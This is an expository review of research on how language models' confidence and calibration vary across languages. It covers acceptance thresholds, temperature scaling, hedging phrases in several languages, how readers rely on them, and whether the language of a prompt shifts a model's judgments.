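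Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, found a related problem in decision models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. They tested the models on 1,000 voice assistant requests, each in 51 languages, with a 90% confidence threshold. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna correctly recognized a request for the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, but its confidence was 98%, 52% and 30% respectively, so only the English answer would have been accepted. Over the whole test, 59% of its English answers met the threshold, compared with 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese.

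When a model answered a request correctly in both English and another language, the English answer still passed the threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average depending on the model. The error rate among answers that passed rose much less. For gpt-6-luna, it rose from 5.1% in English to 8.1% in the worst language.

Du and colleagues' models look overconfident outside English, while Yao and colleagues' look underconfident. But a perfectly calibrated model could produce Yao and colleagues' result. Suppose a model gives 98% confidence to familiar phrases and 60% to unfamiliar ones, and is right exactly that often. If more phrases are unfamiliar in Swahili, more of its correct Swahili answers will have 60% confidence and fall below the threshold. For gpt-6-luna, the expected calibration error (ECE) in every language was within 1.8 points of the English figure, so its calibration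 may hardly have changed even though far fewer requests went through.

The difference was even larger for requests that people had written in African languages. Yao and colleagues compared 622 of these requests with human translations into English, and correct English versions passed the threshold more often, by 25 to 33 points. The advantage of English therefore doesn't come only from using tests first written in English.

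### Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 in Tamil

The 25 models that Du and colleagues tested are all adaptations or combinations of three underlying models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8. The table shows how much of the variation among the 325 model-language pairs each factor explains.

| Source of variation | Loss of accuracy | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 60% | 42% |
| Underlying model | 34% | 20% |
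| Differences between models built on the same underlying model | 3% | 22% |

Most of the 34% comes from underlying models doing badly in particular languages, not from some models being worse in every language. The last row suggests that a developer's tuning has little effect on how much accuracy a model loses outside English but a noticeable effect on whether its confidence drops too. The most accurate model overall ranked 17th on the English leaderboard and had an average gap of +0.1 points, while the leaderboard's top model had a gap of +2.4.

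Language matters more for calibration than for optimism, where Cho and Koshiyama found that the choice of model had the larger effect. But the two studies measured different things, because Du and colleagues compared each model with its own English results, which removes any bias that the model has in every language.

The difference between underlying models was largest in Tamil. The eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 15.4 points of accuracy on average, and the thirteen built on Gemma 4 lost 4.0. Their confidence gaps were +5.3 and +1.5, so confidence must have fallen by about 10 points in the Qwen3.8 models, well short of their loss in accuracy, and by about 2.5 points in the Gemma models. One developer had built a model on each, and the Qwen3.8 version lost 15.0 points of accuracy while the Gemma 4 version lost 3.0.

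The models had this weakness before anyone tuned them to make decisions. Untuned Qwen3.8 lost 21.4 points in Tamil and untuned Gemma 4 lost 3.9. Further training can reduce the loss. Qwen3.8 lost 19.6 points in Tamil after Du and colleagues tuned it on 24,000 English items, and 11.9 when they replaced 8,000 of those items with Tamil ones. Untuned Qwen3.5 lost 16.3 points, but two published models built on it lost only 4.6 on average, so a better training method evidently exists.

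### Recalibrating with 50, 200 or 500 answers

A company that can't retrain a model can still adjust how it uses the model's confidence, if it has some marked answers in the language. One option is to choose a new threshold. Another is temperature scaling, which makes all the probabilities more or less extreme:

new probability = p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T)

Here p is the original probability of an option, the sum runs over all the options, and T is the temperature. If a model gives two options 90% and 10%, a temperature of 2 changes them to 75% and 25%. The options stay in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change. Both methods need only the model's probabilities, unlike the averaging of earlier layers that Zhou and colleagues tried.

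Du and colleagues tested both methods with different numbers of marked items. The table gives averages over the 25 models.

| | Setting from English | 50 items | 200 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of accepted answers, 13 languages | 92.5% | 93.7% | 94.7% | 94.9% |
| Accuracy of accepted answers, Tamil | 89.9% | 93.4% | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| ECE after temperature scaling, 13 languages | 3.8 points | 4.1 points | 3.2 points | 2.9 points |
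| ECE after temperature scaling, Tamil | 3.9 points | 4.0 points | 3.0 points | 2.7 points |

Setting the threshold with 50 items brought most of the improvement in Tamil, and using 200 nearly reached the target of 95%. Temperature scaling needed more items. The average ECE was 4.1 points without scaling. Scaling with 50 items did not reduce it on average, while scaling with 500 reduced it by a little over a quarter. A temperature chosen on English answers overcorrected, turning an average overconfidence of 2.7 points into an underconfidence of 2.1. For the two models built on Qwen3.5, temperature scaling made calibration worse even with 500 items.

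A threshold that works on average can still fail when it is chosen from an unlucky sample. When Yao and colleagues chose a threshold for each language to keep errors to 5%, the error rate exceeded 5% about half the time, even with 500 marked answers. A few hundred answers are enough to improve a threshold but often too few to guarantee that it meets its target. Yao and colleagues also tried a stricter statistical procedure, which accepts a threshold only if the data give 90% confidence that it meets the target. With 300 marked answers per language, it found an acceptable threshold in 63% of trials for Microsoft's model, 55% for Perplexity's and 11% for OpenAI's.

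### Putting the question or the reasoning into English

Translating requests into English is another option. When Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini translate every request before it reached the decision model, the English advantage among correctly answered requests shrank from 8.6–11.7 points to 0.8–1.4. With each language's threshold set separately to allow 5% errors, English coverage was still 7 to 14 points higher than the average of the other languages.

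Changing only the language in which a model reasons may be enough to improve its uncertainty estimates in low-resource languages. In *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning*, Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues (2026) compared nine ways of estimating a model's uncertainty in 22 languages, on questions that models answered after long written reasoning. When the question stayed in a low-resource language but the model reasoned in English, the estimates improved substantially and the gap between low- and high-resource languages closed. They conclude that the models mostly understand questions in low-resource languages, and that the problem arises when they have to write in them.

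Confidence estimates based on word probabilities worked best for smaller models, while asking the model how confident it was worked better for larger ones. Much of the multilingual research uses probabilities from small open models, so its findings may not apply to the confidence that a large assistant states.

Asking questions in English doesn't always make a model's confidence more reliable, even when it gets more answers right. Mitra and Agrawal (2026), in *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, gave Qwen3-4B questions in Urdu and Yoruba, and then the same questions in English. On a reading test, accuracy rose from 46% to 85% in English, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 9.4 to 6.5 points. On a harder knowledge test with ten options per question, accuracy rose from 29% to 36%, but ECE also rose, from 12.8 to 18.2 points.

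There is also some evidence for keeping the question and answer in the same language. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small open models in six languages. On two of three tests, the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better when the researchers asked for the answer in the language of the question. This doesn't really contradict Alfarano and colleagues, because these models gave short answers without long reasoning. Part of the effect may come from the automatic grader, which agreed with human reviewers more often when the question and answer were in the same language.

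### Chat models on Marathi questions

There is much less evidence on large chat assistants. Sahil Kale's *Beyond Calibration* (a different paper from the Qwen3.8-27B study with the same short title) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in English and in Marathi, a language of western India. Kale asked each model for a confidence figure before and after it answered each question. The questions covered trivia, mathematics and logic puzzles. Google's translation service produced the Marathi versions, and native speakers checked samples.

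GPT-5.4's calibration changed little after translation, with ECE shifting by between −1.6 and +3.0 points across the three subjects and two confidence figures. Claude's ECE changed by about as much in mathematics and logic, except for one rise of 4.0 points, but rose by 5.1 and 4.5 points on trivia. However, GPT-5.4 was already poorly calibrated on logic puzzles in English, with an ECE of 48 points before answering and 29 after.

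Kale also had native speakers write 201 questions about local events, based on Marathi news reports. One question was where in the city of Nashik a tribunal halted tree felling. The table compares ECE on these questions with ECE on trivia.

| | English trivia | Trivia translated into Marathi | Local questions in Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, before answering | 19.5 | 20.5 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5.4, after answering | 19.4 | 18.9 | 28.7 |
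| Claude Sonnet 4.6, before answering | 7.1 | 12.2 | 37.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, after answering | 7.7 | 12.2 | 25.5 |

The local questions raised the error far more than translation did. The models' confidence before answering was also barely better than chance at separating questions they would get right from those they would get wrong. A likely reason is that the models had read little about these events and did not lower their confidence enough to allow for it.

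But the local questions differ from the translated trivia in other ways, as Kale acknowledges. People marked the local answers on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the trivia answers had to match a reference. Some of the questions may also be ambiguous. One asks which city a party leader was touring in 2023, when the leader could easily have toured several. Asking the models the local questions in English would show whether the language has any effect.

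Kale's results fit those of Du and colleagues better than they first seem to. A change of two or three points in ECE is small relative to an error of 20 or 40, but it is as large as the confidence gap that Du and colleagues found in Tamil. Kale's test could not have reliably detected a gap of that size, because it used 400 to 750 questions per subject and most figures had a margin of error of two to six points. ECE also measures only the size of the calibration error, so changes in it can't show whether the models became more or less confident.

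### Less knowledge or a different habit?

A model can be more overconfident in one language than in another because it is less accurate there or because it states higher confidence. Suppose a model gives every answer 85% confidence, and gets 85% of English questions right but only 77% of Tamil ones. It is well calibrated in English and 8 points overconfident in Tamil, although it assigns confidence the same way in both. Another model might get 85% right in both languages but give 85% confidence in English and 93% in Tamil. It is also 8 points overconfident in Tamil, but here its confidence changes with the language. The first pattern resembles the results of the 33-country study of people, and the second those of the 1989 comparison of Chinese and American students.

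Untuned Gemma 4 fits the first pattern almost perfectly. In the tests by Du and colleagues, its accuracy was on average 2.8 points lower outside English, while its confidence was 0.2 points higher. After the researchers tuned it on decision tasks in English and the 13 other languages, its confidence gap shrank from +3.0 to +1.1, although it still lost almost as much accuracy outside English. Training can therefore make a model less confident in languages where it is less accurate. The published decision models already show this to some extent, because their average confidence fell in every language.

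In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) tested two small open models on 2,816 English exam questions and 4,927 Arabic ones. The two causes are hard to separate in this study because the English and Arabic tests aren't parallel.

| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Error rate on the 20% most confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
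| Qwen2.5-7B, English | 56.1% | 94.8% | 38.7 points | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arabic | 43.0% | 91.6% | 48.6 points | 35.4% |
| Jais-adapted-7B, English | 36.9% | 61.1% | 24.2 points | 44.8% |
| Jais-adapted-7B, Arabic | 30.8% | 61.8% | 31.0 points | 54.3% |

Jais, a model adapted for Arabic, was about equally confident in both languages but less accurate in Arabic, so it looks more overconfident there. The Arabic questions may have been harder because they came from different exams on different subjects and some had more options, and Mariya does not attribute the difference to language. Some of Jais's confidence may not reflect medical knowledge, since it chose option C for 60% of the Arabic questions in the main analysis.

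By contrast, *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026) suggests that models may be relatively underconfident outside English. When asked to judge how difficult texts were to read, models stated an average confidence of 77% for texts in other languages and 81% for English ones. However, these texts weren't parallel either.

Two results avoid the problem by holding accuracy constant. Yeom and colleagues had models judge whether their own answers were correct, and changed only the language of the instruction asking for that judgment. The answers and their accuracy stayed the same, yet ECE moved by up to 4 points. This is good evidence that language alone can affect confidence. But the effect is small next to the models' overall ECE of 27 to 37 points, and ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so it doesn't show which languages make a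 model more confident.

Huang and colleagues found that models' confidence in Yoruba rose after tuning while their accuracy hardly changed, so missing knowledge can't explain the rise. But tuning raised overconfidence in other languages too, so the models did not necessarily end up with a different habit in Yoruba than in English.

The results of Yao and colleagues are only partial evidence of a changed habit. The models accepted fewer non-English requests even among those they got right, but a well-calibrated model with less knowledge in those languages would do the same. The average confidence gap in Du and colleagues' study is not evidence of a changed habit, because incomplete adjustment to lost knowledge is enough to explain it. Their finding about models built on the same underlying model is stronger evidence. Those models lost similar amounts of accuracy, but their confidence fell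 by different amounts, so the adjustment must depend partly on tuning.

Marking errors can also look like a change in confidence. In Yeom and colleagues' study, exact matching of the chosen option showed a 19.8-point difference in accuracy between English and Hindi questions on one test, but an automatic marker would have shown a difference of 3.8 points. With confidence unchanged, that error alone would have hidden 16 points of extra overconfidence in Hindi.

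A cleaner experiment would compare languages at equal accuracy instead of on the same questions. Researchers could choose harder questions in English until a model got as many right as it does in Tamil, and then compare its confidence. Models may be overconfident on difficult questions, as people are. If a model is just as overconfident on the hard English questions as on the Tamil ones, its overconfidence in Tamil has more to do with difficulty than with the language.

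## Words of certainty and how readers take them

Assistants usually express confidence in phrases such as "it's probably" or "I believe", if they express it at all, and rarely give a figure such as 73%. Linguists call these phrases epistemic markers, which can be strengtheners ("I'm certain") or weakeners ("it might be"). Readers decide from the wording how far to trust an answer, so verbal overconfidence depends on the reader as well as the model. The same phrase can suggest 90% to one reader and 70% to another, and a model may choose bolder phrases in one language than in another.

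### What readers make of "very likely"

Some of the best data on how readers in many countries interpret words of certainty come from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives each of its probability phrases a numerical range. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey in 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses, that tested whether the public reads the phrases as the panel intends.

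Participants read eight sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the probability each sentence was meant to convey. One group could consult the panel's table of definitions, as readers of the reports can. The other group saw the numerical range beside each phrase, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

| Phrase | Panel's meaning | Estimates in that range, table only | Estimates in that range, numbers beside the phrase |
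|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | above 66% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | above 90% | 19% | 37% |

In every sample, readers took the phrases to mean something closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical ranges in the sentences raised the average share of correct readings from 27% to 40% and made readings of the phrases more similar across languages. Even so, 60% of estimates fell outside the printed range. Budescu told the news site SciDev.Net that people may have let their own views about the climate influence their estimates.

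The panel's definitions are also part of the problem. Budescu and his colleagues worked out new ranges from how Americans use the four phrases and applied them to the British and Australian answers. About 40% of those answers fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% within the panel's.

### "Likely" in Britain and China

Readers everywhere shared the pull towards 50%, but it can be stronger in some places than others. In *Lost in translation?*, Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013) asked 110 psychology students in London and 84 in Shandong, China, what an expert would mean by each of the panel's seven phrases. The students saw the phrases alone, without a sentence about the climate.

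Excluding "about as likely as not", the British students' answers were 32 points away from 50% on average, and the Chinese students' were 20 points away. The median Chinese student read "very likely" as 70% and "likely" as 50%. Only 6% of the Chinese students put all seven phrases in the panel's order, compared with 37% of the British students.

The researchers repeated the test with 80 people in London's Hyde Park and 105 in a park in Jinan, China. The Chinese medians for "very likely" and "likely" were again 70% and 50%. The distance from 50% was 24 points in London and 19 in Jinan, a smaller difference than before, and it was no longer clearly significant once the researchers allowed for age, gender and education. Some Londoners gave surprisingly high figures for "exceptionally unlikely", and the researchers overheard one of them reasoning that "exceptionally" sounded like a very positive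 word.

Translation explains some, and possibly most, of the difference between the countries. For "unlikely", the panel's Chinese report used a phrase that means "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students read it as 0%. Harris and colleagues used a better translation in their comparison, but they kept the panel's word for "likely", *kěnéng*, which can also mean "possible". They cite a study by Lau and Ranyard in which Chinese speakers used this word for probabilities from 20% to 95%. Because the two groups differed in both language and country, the study can't separate the effect of how Chinese readers interpret experts from the effect of poorly chosen Chinese words.

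Whatever the cause, this caution about other people's words contrasts with the 1989 study, where Beijing participants were overconfident in their own answers. So research on how confident people in a country are in their own answers is a poor guide to how they will read a model's claims of confidence.

### GPT-4o's phrases in five languages

Rathi and colleagues measured both the phrases that models use to express certainty and how readers respond to them. They tested three models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, on 7,494 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, each in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin.

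Models seldom add epistemic markers unless prompted, so the researchers placed ten solved examples before each question. Every example ended with a phrase such as "I'm sure it's A" or "It might be B". Ten people per language had suggested the phrases, half of which expressed certainty and half doubt. The researchers ran the whole test with three sets of examples, which gave 22,482 replies per language from each model.

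Three raters per language then scored the certainty of GPT-4o's phrases from 1 to 7. Phrases scored 1 or 2 counted as weakeners, those scored 6 or 7 as strengtheners, and those in between as moderate. For the Llama models, the researchers trained classifiers to imitate the raters.

GPT-4o's choice of phrases varied a lot by language. Strengtheners made up 42% of its markers in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. Weakeners made up 59% of its markers in Japanese, compared with 4% in English. Linguists have found similar habits among speakers of these languages, who hedge more in Japanese and emphasize more in German and Mandarin. The mix of certain and doubtful examples was the same in every language, so the mix can't explain the differences, but the particular phrases in the examples could.

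These percentages exclude replies without a marker. Despite the examples, GPT-4o included a marker in only 29% of its English replies and 23% of its Mandarin ones, compared with 77% in Japanese. If it tended to omit the marker on certain kinds of question, the earlier percentages cover rather different sets of questions in each language.

How much a model seems to hedge also depends on the raters. The Japanese raters classed *X da to omou* ("I think it's X") as a weakener, while the French raters classed *Je pense que c'est X*, which means the same thing, as moderate. Likewise, "It is likely X" was classed as moderate in English, but its German counterpart, *Es ist wahrscheinlich X*, was classed as a weakener. These differences are reasonable if speakers hear the phrases differently. But they mean a model could translate its English phrases word for word and still seem to hedge more in Japanese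 than in English.

### Bolder wording or lower accuracy?

GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% of the time in Mandarin. Multiplying each error rate by the share of marked replies that were strongly worded gives the share that were both strongly worded and wrong.

| GPT-4o | English | German | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers overall | 19.0% | 22.2% | 24.3% |
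| Markers that were strengtheners | 42% | 53% | 80% |
| Wrong answers among those with a strengthener | 11.3% | 15.4% | 18% |
| Confident and wrong, as a share of marked replies | 4.7% | 8.2% | 14.4% |

GPT-4o made confident errors about three times as often in Mandarin as in English. It used strengtheners 1.9 times as often in Mandarin, and the answers that contained them were wrong 1.6 times as often. Lower accuracy explains much of the difference in how often these answers were wrong, because GPT-4o's overall error rate was 1.3 times as high in Mandarin. The rest may come from using strengtheners more often, because a model that marks 80% of its answers as certain, rather than 42%, has to include more of its weaker answers.

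The bolder wording accounts for more of the difference than the lower accuracy does, so it is more likely than most of the results on numerical confidence to reflect a real change of habit between languages. The exact size of the change is uncertain, because the Mandarin raters agreed with each other less than the raters in any other language did, and raters generally disagreed most about whether a phrase was moderate or strong.

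Rathi and colleagues correctly report that confident answers were wrong more often outside English in all three models, but in the Llama models nearly all of the increase comes from lower overall accuracy. In German and Japanese, Llama 70B's use of a strengthener gave almost no information about whether its answer was right. The model was wrong on 65.5% of all the German questions and on 66.4% of those it answered with a strengthener. In Japanese, the figures were 54.1% and 53.1%.

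The results for the smaller Llama model are even harder to interpret. It got 23% of the German questions right, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, although Meta lists German as a supported language. It did better in Japanese and Mandarin, which Meta doesn't list. A problem with the format or the translation seems more likely than a complete inability to process German.

### The same readers in two languages

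For the second half of the study, Rathi and colleagues recruited 135 people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, with 45 in each group. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, with the order of the languages chosen at random. Under each question, they saw the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "It is most likely", but not the answer itself. They then chose whether to use the AI's answer or look the answer up later.

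Because people couldn't judge the answer, they had to rely almost entirely on its wording. The researchers multiplied how often people relied on strengtheners by how often a model's strongly worded answers were wrong. They call the result overreliance risk, the chance that a reader accepts a strongly worded answer that is wrong.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers relied on a strengthener | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
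| GPT-4o was wrong after a strengthener | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Overreliance risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The risk in Japanese was nearly 1.6 times the risk in English, because readers relied on strengtheners 1.2 times as often and GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong 1.3 times as often. The model therefore contributed slightly more to the difference than the readers did. Readers were warier in French than in English, which offset much of the model's higher error rate in French.

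GPT-4o often hedges in Japanese, but this may not make Japanese readers safer. A hedge protects readers only if it makes them less likely to accept the answer, and the Japanese speakers relied more on answers with every kind of marker, including weakeners, in Japanese than in English.

Readers' greater willingness to accept answers in one language, hedged or not, can cancel out the effect of extra hedging in that language. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model gives 100 wrong answers in English and 100 in Japanese. In English, it hedges on 10. Readers accept 30% of the hedged answers and 65% of the other 90, or about 62 in total (3 + 58.5). In Japanese, it hedges on 60. Readers accept 50% of the hedged answers and 80% of the other 40, which is also 62 (30 + 32). If readers responded to Japanese wording as they do to English wording, they would accept only 44.

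A likely explanation is that Japanese speakers hear "I think" so often that they no longer take it as a warning. When people say it even about things they know well, a listener who checked every such statement would waste a lot of time.

Using the same readers makes this good evidence about language, but it is weaker evidence about readers in Japan, many of whom don't speak advanced English. The English figure in the table is also an average over all three groups of bilinguals, so the comparison between 66.3% and 78.9% is partly between different people.

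The overreliance figures also cover only strongly worded answers. GPT-4o may give fewer of those in Japanese, since weakeners made up 59% of its markers. If strengtheners made up less than about 27% of them, readers would accept fewer strongly worded errors per 100 marked replies in Japanese than in English, even though each strongly worded reply carries a higher risk. A full comparison would add up the errors that readers accept after weak, moderate, strong and unmarked answers.

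Answers without a marker probably matter most in everyday use, because models usually produce plain statements such as "The answer is", and readers relied on these even more than on strengtheners. Raters also preferred plain statements in the preference data that Zhou and colleagues examined. French and German readers trusted plain statements somewhat less in their own language than in English.

The reliance test left out Mandarin because the models produced so few Mandarin weakeners. This is unfortunate because GPT-4o's wording was boldest in Mandarin. The bold wording might do less harm than the error rates suggest if readers in China discount strong words as much as Harris and colleagues' participants did, but we can't tell from these data whether they do.

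### Hedges that nobody asked for

No newer study seems to have repeated the five-language comparison, and the models in it are now more than two years old. One of its main weaknesses was that the prompt contained example phrases. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) addresses this by measuring how often models hedge without being asked to. They hedged on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedges carried some information, since 64% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40% of unhedged ones.

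But three-quarters of the errors came without any hedge. A reader given one right and one wrong answer, picked at random, would identify the right one from the wording only 56% of the time. Readers who learned to distrust hedged answers would still accept most of the errors.

A model can pick up hedging habits from its training text, and these habits need not reflect what it knows. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small base model entirely on Classical Chinese, the written language of imperial China. The model's perplexity, which rises as text becomes less probable to the model, was 2.4 times as high for invented historical events as for real ones.

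Yet the model expressed doubt more often in replies to familiar kinds of question (8.3%) than to unfamiliar ones (3.5%), the reverse of what it should do. In the old texts, ministers often tell the emperor that "this foolish minister does not know" and then answer in confident detail. The model seems to have learned this polite formula, which could look like doubt, along with the occasions for using it. The difference in hedging is only suggestive because it comes from seven snapshots of a single training run.

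Chen and colleagues also tested three small Japanese base models and found that they almost never hedged, while GPT-4o hedged in most of its marked Japanese replies. The models differ in size, training text and prompts as well as post-training, so we can't tell which of these matters. Still, training on a lot of Japanese text evidently isn't enough to make a model hedge often in Japanese.

### Do models and readers mean the same thing by a word?

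A model that hedges sensibly could still mislead people if it used "likely" for different probabilities than they do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to turn eleven English words and phrases into numbers. They compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

The models ranked the words in the same order as people did and mostly gave similar numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at 51% on average and people at 37%. People disagree most about this word. Some take it to mean almost no chance, and others about even odds. The models also gave words such as "unlikely" and "improbable" somewhat higher numbers than people did.

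The models were more consistent than people in one respect. Their average figures for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 96%, while people's add up to 85%. The models' total amounts to a slightly negative Skew. Most models had a positive Skew on OptimismBench, though, so understanding the words for probability doesn't guarantee consistent probabilities.

The good match in English may not hold in translation. Suppose a model gives a treatment a 75% chance of working, and writes "likely" in English and *kěnéng* in Chinese. *Kěnéng* is the climate panel's official Chinese term for "likely", but the median Chinese participant in both of Harris and colleagues' samples read it as 50%.

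A model may also know what a word means without using it that way. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, estimated how confident a model was when it used each marker, regardless of what people mean by it. The markers kept roughly the same order from one task to another, but the level of confidence behind each one shifted. A reader who had learned from experience how much confidence a model's "it is likely" reflected on one kind of question could therefore misjudge it on another, even in the same language.

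### Doubt in a verb ending

Some languages build part of this information into their grammar, so a search for phrases like "I think" would miss it. A Turkish speaker describing a past event usually chooses between two verb endings. *Ahmet Ali'yi gördü* means that Ahmet saw Ali, and suggests that the speaker witnessed it or vouches for it. *Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş* means that Ahmet apparently saw Ali, and that the speaker heard this from someone else or inferred it from evidence.

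Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, tested whether the choice of ending also depends on how much the speaker trusts the source. They asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water..." and "According to the lady next door, the water...". When people used one of the two endings, they chose the one that expresses more commitment 68% of the time after a trustworthy source and 52% of the time after a doubtful one.

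The researchers then gave 200 such sentences to ten language models, most of them fairly small and several tuned for Turkish. In the first of three versions of the test, only two models shifted reliably in the same direction as people. A third, Orbita, shifted reliably in the opposite direction, using the committed ending 67.5% of the time after a trustworthy source and 81.5% after a doubtful one. The rest showed no reliable difference or gave too few usable answers.

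Google's Gemma 3 27B was one of the two models that shifted in the same direction as people. It used the committed ending 98.5% of the time when the source was trustworthy and 88.9% of the time when the source was someone like the lady next door.

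## Whether a model takes on the outlook of the language it is asked in

GPT-4o hedges more in Japanese than in English and sounds more certain in Mandarin, much as linguists describe speakers of those languages. Perhaps a model asked a question in Japanese answers with something like a Japanese outlook. If so, its estimates and choices, as well as its phrasing, should move toward those of people in Japan. Bilingual people are a useful comparison because switching languages doesn't change where they grew up.

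### The same people in a second language

In *The Foreign-Language Effect*, Keysar, Hayakawa and An (2012) tested 121 students at American universities, all native English speakers who had learned Japanese. The students chose between two medicines for a disease that would otherwise kill 600,000 people. Medicine A would save 200,000 people for certain. Medicine B had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, and otherwise would save no one. Half the students read the same options described by the number of deaths, so that with medicine A "400,000 will die".

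Among students who read the problem in English, 77% chose the certain option when the problem described lives saved, but only 47% did when it described deaths. Psychologists call this a framing effect. Among students who read the problem in Japanese, the description made no significant difference.

Korean students showed the reverse, with a framing effect in Korean and none in English. The effect therefore appeared in English in one experiment but not in the other, depending on whether English was the person's native language. A control experiment in Spanish ruled out the possibility that people answer at random in a foreign language. When the researchers made the gamble much more attractive, the share choosing the certain option fell from 75% to 14%.

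The usual explanation is that a foreign language arouses less emotion. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making*, a 2026 review, describes a similar result for optimism. Native German speakers overestimated the chance of good events and underestimated the chance of bad ones, but both errors were smaller in English or French than in German. A researcher who compared Germans with Americans by testing both in English could therefore mistake an effect of using a foreign language for a difference between the countries.

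The effect is less dependable than the early experiments suggested. Del Maschio, Crespi and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making depends on language*, combined 91 experiments with 13,886 participants and found an odds ratio of 1.34, which means that if half the people made the less emotional choice in their native language, about 57% would make it in a foreign one. But results varied so much that they expect the odds ratio in similar experiments to fall anywhere between 0.29 and 6.11. That range implies that about a third of such experiments would have an effect in the opposite direction, although they say the great majority should find the usual effect.

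Of the 91 experiments, 79% used moral dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save five, so they provide little evidence about judgments of probability. According to the 2026 review, the effect is often absent when a task is emotionally neutral or mainly numerical. Milczarski, Borkowska and Białek (2025) asked 229 Polish speakers who were proficient in English to put numbers on 29 probability phrases in both languages. The numbers differed between languages for only 13 phrases, and the differences were small, with some numbers higher in Polish and others higher in English.

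These findings suggest two patterns to look for in a model. If English, which dominates most models' training, works like a native language, switching to any other language should change a model's answers in roughly the same way. If each language instead brings its own culture's outlook, Japanese should move the answers toward those of Japanese speakers, and French toward those of French speakers.

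### Chinese and American choices about risk

Differences between cultures can also appear in questions that leave little room for varied wording. In *Cross-National Differences in Risk Preference and Lay Predictions*, Hsee and Weber (1999) asked 99 students in Chicago and 110 in Shanghai to choose between a guaranteed sum and a coin toss. In one set of questions, the coin toss paid 2,000 or nothing, and the guaranteed sum rose in steps from 400 to 1,600. The Americans chose in dollars and the Chinese in yuan, because students in Chicago spent about as many dollars per month as students in Shanghai spent yuan.

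Hsee and Weber scored each set of answers from 1 (always took the guaranteed option) to 8 (always gambled). The Chinese students averaged 4.23 over all the questions and the Americans 3.41. When the prize was 2,000, the average American score corresponds to giving up the gamble for a guaranteed 600 to 800, and the average Chinese score to giving it up for 800 to 1,000.

Students in both countries predicted the opposite of the actual difference when asked what other students would choose, giving Americans an average score of 4.60 and Chinese 3.97. Hsee and Weber attribute this to stereotypes of adventurous Americans, familiar from films and sports.

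In a second study, the Chinese participants took more risks with investments than the Americans did, but not with medical or academic decisions. Hsee and Weber suggest that people in China can count on more financial help from family and friends if a gamble fails. Such help would reduce the loss from a bad investment but not the harm from a failed treatment. If that explanation is right, the difference comes from people's circumstances rather than from the Chinese language.

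This is a problem for the idea that a model absorbs a culture's judgments from its texts. A model trained on what people write about Americans and Chinese might easily learn the stereotype both groups believed instead of the choices they actually make.

### GPT and ERNIE in Chinese and English

The best-known claim that language changes a model's outlook comes from Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*. They gave psychological questionnaires and tasks to OpenAI's GPT in Chinese and English, then repeated the work with ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. GPT's answers in Chinese put more weight on relationships and groups and showed a more holistic style of thought, while its answers in English were more individualistic and analytic. Psychologists would predict the same differences between Chinese and American people.

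The seven tasks included judging whether someone's behavior came from their character or their situation, judging whether an argument was convincing when logic and intuition disagreed, and estimating how likely things were to change. The third of these is the closest to a judgment of probability. The researchers ran each measure 100 times per language, Dolan (2026) reports in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*.

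Repeating a question shows how consistently a model answers it, but not whether the result extends to other questions. In *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) say that the task on logic and intuition had only four items. They wrote new versions of the tasks with 30 to 60 items each and gave them to eight models, including newer versions of GPT and ERNIE. They conclude that the language of the prompt had a negligible effect.

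Their results support Lu and colleagues slightly more than that. They report seven significant effects of language across four tasks and eight models, when chance alone would produce one or two. Two of the seven were in GPT. But no model showed an effect on the logic task, so none showed one on all four.

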